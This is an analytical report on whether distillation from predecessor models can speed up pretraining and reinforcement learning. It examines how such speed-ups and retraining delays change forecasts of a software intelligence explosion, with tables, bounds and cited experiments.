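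Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per FLOP than pretraining, because the model has to generate long answers one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak capacity. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of FLOP would take roughly two to five times as long in reinforcement learning as in pretraining on the same chips. A developer who estimates f from FLOP alone will therefore overestimate it.

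### Inheriting the reinforcement-learning stage

A successor may also be able to inherit some of this later training, for example through on-policy distillation, the method OPAL used on converted models. In this method, a teacher scores the student's own answers token by token. The teacher would be the old model after its reinforcement learning, and the student would be the new model before its own.

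In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then used each one to teach untrained students of all five sizes. When teacher and student were the same size, the student's best score came within 0.5 points of the score from direct reinforcement learning. Students always outperformed teachers smaller than themselves.

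A student with a weak teacher still missed much of the gain. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.3% with a teacher of its own size but only 77.7% with the smallest teacher, about ten points below what direct reinforcement learning would have given it. A developer could use the old model for a quick start and then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, though these experiments did not measure how much time that would save. As in pretraining, the developer needs to stop in time. This requires a separate test, because in some runs the student's accuracy fell while its score from the teacher kept rising.

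Speeding up reinforcement learning could matter as much as speeding up pretraining. Suppose a 12-month cycle has three months of pretraining, three of reinforcement learning and six of other work. Making pretraining 1.4 times faster shortens the cycle to 11.1 months. If on-policy distillation also made reinforcement learning three times faster, an assumed figure, the cycle would take 9.1 months, which is 1.31 times faster overall.

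The experiments covered only school and competition mathematics, with teachers and students from one model family. A new flagship model also needs skills that its predecessor never learned, and using the predecessor as a teacher can't shorten the training for those skills.

### How retraining enters forecasts of faster AI progress

Pretraining time matters most in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. In his Forethought note on retraining, Tom Davidson's central estimate is that if new models needed no training time, software would have to double in quality five times before the pace of progress doubled.

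With retraining, six doublings of training efficiency are needed instead of five. Five doublings make the research twice as fast, but the training runs still take as long as before. To halve their length, the developer has to use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of training a better one. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed.

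On this scale, a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 equals about half to two thirds of one software doubling. It provides part of the speed-up needed to halve training time the first time and contributes nothing to later halvings.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the extra doubling to a larger simulation of thousands of possible futures, with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The probability of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with the retraining adjustment and 56% without it. Retraining makes little difference in this simulation partly because the adjustment works in both directions. When progress is slowing down, developers can use longer training runs, which reduces the slowdown.

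Davidson's spreadsheet model produces much longer delays. It starts with an AI system that took 100 days to train and can do all AI research. Half of the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training. The explosion ends when capability goes to infinity, which stands in for whatever limit real systems would reach.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day first run | Months with a 30-day first run |
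|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The delays are larger because software progress in the spreadsheet is already about ten times faster than today while the first run still takes three months. If automation arrives gradually, developers will probably have shortened their runs by then. (The exact figures need some caution. The note's text says effective training compute has grown 100-fold after 200 days, but its table shows a 13-fold increase.)

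A speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 would shorten a 100-day run to between 71 and 63 days. Interpolating in the middle row gives an explosion of roughly 13 to 14 months instead of 16. This reduction would be useful, but attributing it to help from a predecessor would double-count that help, which the 16-month figure already includes.

### What the spreadsheet assumes about inheritance

Davidson's spreadsheet adds each day's training to all earlier training. Old compute keeps its full value, and new compute counts for more as algorithms improve. In practice, this would mean training one model continuously and upgrading its design along the way, with full inheritance from every earlier version. A longer Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson describes this assumed retraining as "continuous and cumulative".

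Davidson's note mentions that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation startup Mechanize, made a version in which every new model has to be trained from scratch. The note gives no results for that version, but a simpler calculation shows why training from scratch matters. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every 30 days regardless of what the models can do, the existing model took 100 days to train, and all the chips are available for training.

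| Training method | Effective compute after 100 days, relative to the existing model |
|---|---|
| Continue the old model, with full inheritance | 4.9 |
| Wait 57 days, then train from scratch for 43 | 1.6 |
| Start from scratch immediately | 1.0 |

The third developer gains nothing from 100 days of work because the run uses the algorithms available on its first day. The second developer chooses the best possible starting date. The 43-day run length is again equal to 1/g, but progress is now much faster.

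Over longer periods, the gap between the first two methods settles at a factor of e (about 2.7), or 43 days of progress. Making every from-scratch run 1.4 to 1.6 times faster would recover 15 to 20 of those days. In a real feedback loop, the gap would slow progress more, because a weaker model would also do research more slowly.

Realistic help from a predecessor therefore moves a forecast from Erdil's assumption towards Davidson's. It doesn't shorten the explosion to less than the 16 months Davidson calculated, because his model already assumes the best case.

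### A simple bound on what a predecessor can save

The following bound is this report's own reasoning, not a published result. Suppose the compute spent on the predecessor counts in full towards the successor, but for no more than that. If the predecessor used a fraction ρ of the compute that the successor would need from scratch, the remaining run needs a fraction 1 − ρ. Then

saving ≤ ρ, and s ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ).

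A predecessor trained with a tenth of its successor's compute can shorten the successor's pretraining run by at most a tenth, a speed-up of 1.11 times, while one trained with half the compute can shorten it by at most half, a speed-up of 2 times.

The limit depends on how quickly compute grows between generations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. The last column below also accounts for algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year, as in Epoch's estimate of the longest training run. After a year of such progress, a developer could reproduce the old model with a third of its original compute, so the old training is worth less.

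| Time between generations | Predecessor's share of compute | Largest speed-up | Largest speed-up allowing for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 76% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 45% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 20% | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 24 months | 4% | 1.04 | 1.00 |

A speed-up of 1.4 requires a predecessor trained with at least 29% of the successor's compute. On these trends, the two generations could be at most about nine months apart, or five and a half months with better algorithms. SALT's teacher used about half as much compute as its student, and LET's teacher used many times as much as its student, so a developer planning a tenfold jump in compute should not expect the same speed-ups.

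Training compute doesn't always grow from one model to the next. An article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page explains why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. In such a case, the bound sets no limit, and using the older model as a teacher would be closer to compression.

### What could raise or lower the saving

The bound includes only the compute used to train the predecessor. A finished model can also select, rewrite or check text, and the better data could raise the gain above the bound. Small generators rephrased text about as well as large ones, so even a tiny ρ may allow a large gain.

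Removing noise could also beat the bound, since even a teacher of the student's own size improved its student. But where text was plentiful, running the teacher during the student's training would probably have cancelled that gain.

Other effects reduce the saving. A larger network learns more from each token, so it needs less compute to match its predecessor than the predecessor used. In the earlier estimate, a successor with twice the predecessor's compute caught up after 20% of its run, compared with the 50% that the bound allows. Inherited weights can also slow later learning, and a converted model may need extra training to recover abilities such as recall.

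Calendar time also includes engineering. Connecting a teacher, converting a tokenizer or testing for inherited defects could easily take two weeks. That would cancel out more than half of the 26 days saved in the first example, unless engineers finish the work before the run is due to start.

### A constant factor or one that compounds

Only the size of the speed-up matters for a single successor, but over many generations it matters more whether the speed-up grows. Eth and Davidson give a formula for a series in which each training run lasts k times as long as the one before. If k is below 1 and the first run takes T months, an unlimited number of runs takes T / (1 − k) months in total. With a two-month first run and k = 0.9, the total is 20 months.

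Making every run 1.4 times faster reduces the total to 14 months. If the speed-up instead grew by 10% with each generation, starting from none, k would fall to 0.82 and the total to 11 months. If k were 1 without any speed-up, so that runs never got shorter, an unlimited series of runs would take forever even with a constant speed-up, but would take 22 months with one that grew by 10% each generation.

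Full inheritance alone does not make the speed-up grow. If each generation has five times the compute of the last, its ancestors together add 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1/4 of the compute of its own run, so the speed-up stays at 1.25 however long the chain becomes. The speed-up grows only if the generations move closer together, so that each inherits a larger share. In Davidson's spreadsheet, the generations are infinitely close because training never stops.

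Some experiments support full inheritance over short distances. Wang and colleagues found that grown models performed about as well as models trained from scratch with the same total compute, so the early training had kept its value. In Knowledge Inheritance, a third-generation student learned more from a teacher that had been taught by an earlier model than from one that had not.

Other evidence suggests that the gains level off. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, the third student in a chain was slightly worse than the second. Bao and colleagues tested chains in which a small expert taught a larger student, which then taught a still larger one. In every chain, the final student did worse than one taught directly by the smallest expert, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than that expert. The intermediate models had no reinforcement learning of their own, so a real successor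 might pass on more to the next model.

These chains covered only a few steps and mostly small models. Their results fit a roughly constant speedup better than a growing one, but none tested the frequent, small updates that would make the gains from inheritance compound.

### The best cases for and against fast inheritance

Forethought's researchers make the best case for large savings. If retraining became the main delay, developers would have a strong reason to avoid it. Eth and Davidson suggest that they could modify parts of existing models, rely on shorter fine-tuning, or improve the software around a model. Frequent updates would also keep the difference in compute between versions small, and the bound allows the largest savings when that difference is small. Davidson also argues that an intelligence explosion in under ten months becomes much more plausible if leading training runs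 take a month or less by the time AI automates research.

According to Anthropic figures reported by 新智元, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude could lead rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If this continues and shortens the other stages of the cycle, pretraining will take up a growing share of each cycle, and developers will gain more by shortening it.

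Erdil is the most prominent sceptic in this debate. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, reject an intelligence explosion as implausible. Davidson and Houlden cite a separate article in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Both objections concern the explosion as a whole, and retraining is only one part of it.

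The best argument against fast inheritance in particular is that the most valuable discoveries may be the hardest to combine with old weights. A small improvement to the training recipe can take effect partway through a run, but a replacement for the transformer probably can't, so a developer who insists on keeping the old weights may have to forgo the new architecture. The paradigm tax in Forethought's article on data bottlenecks may similarly lead developers to avoid a promising technique rather than pay to create the missing training text.

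According to the same article, some algorithmic advances may work only at larger scale, so progress could be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2. Halving it gives 0.6, although their estimate already allows for some limits on compute. At 0.6, each software doubling would take longer than the last. Each model would arrive sooner if a predecessor made every run 1.4 times faster, but the doublings would still slow down.
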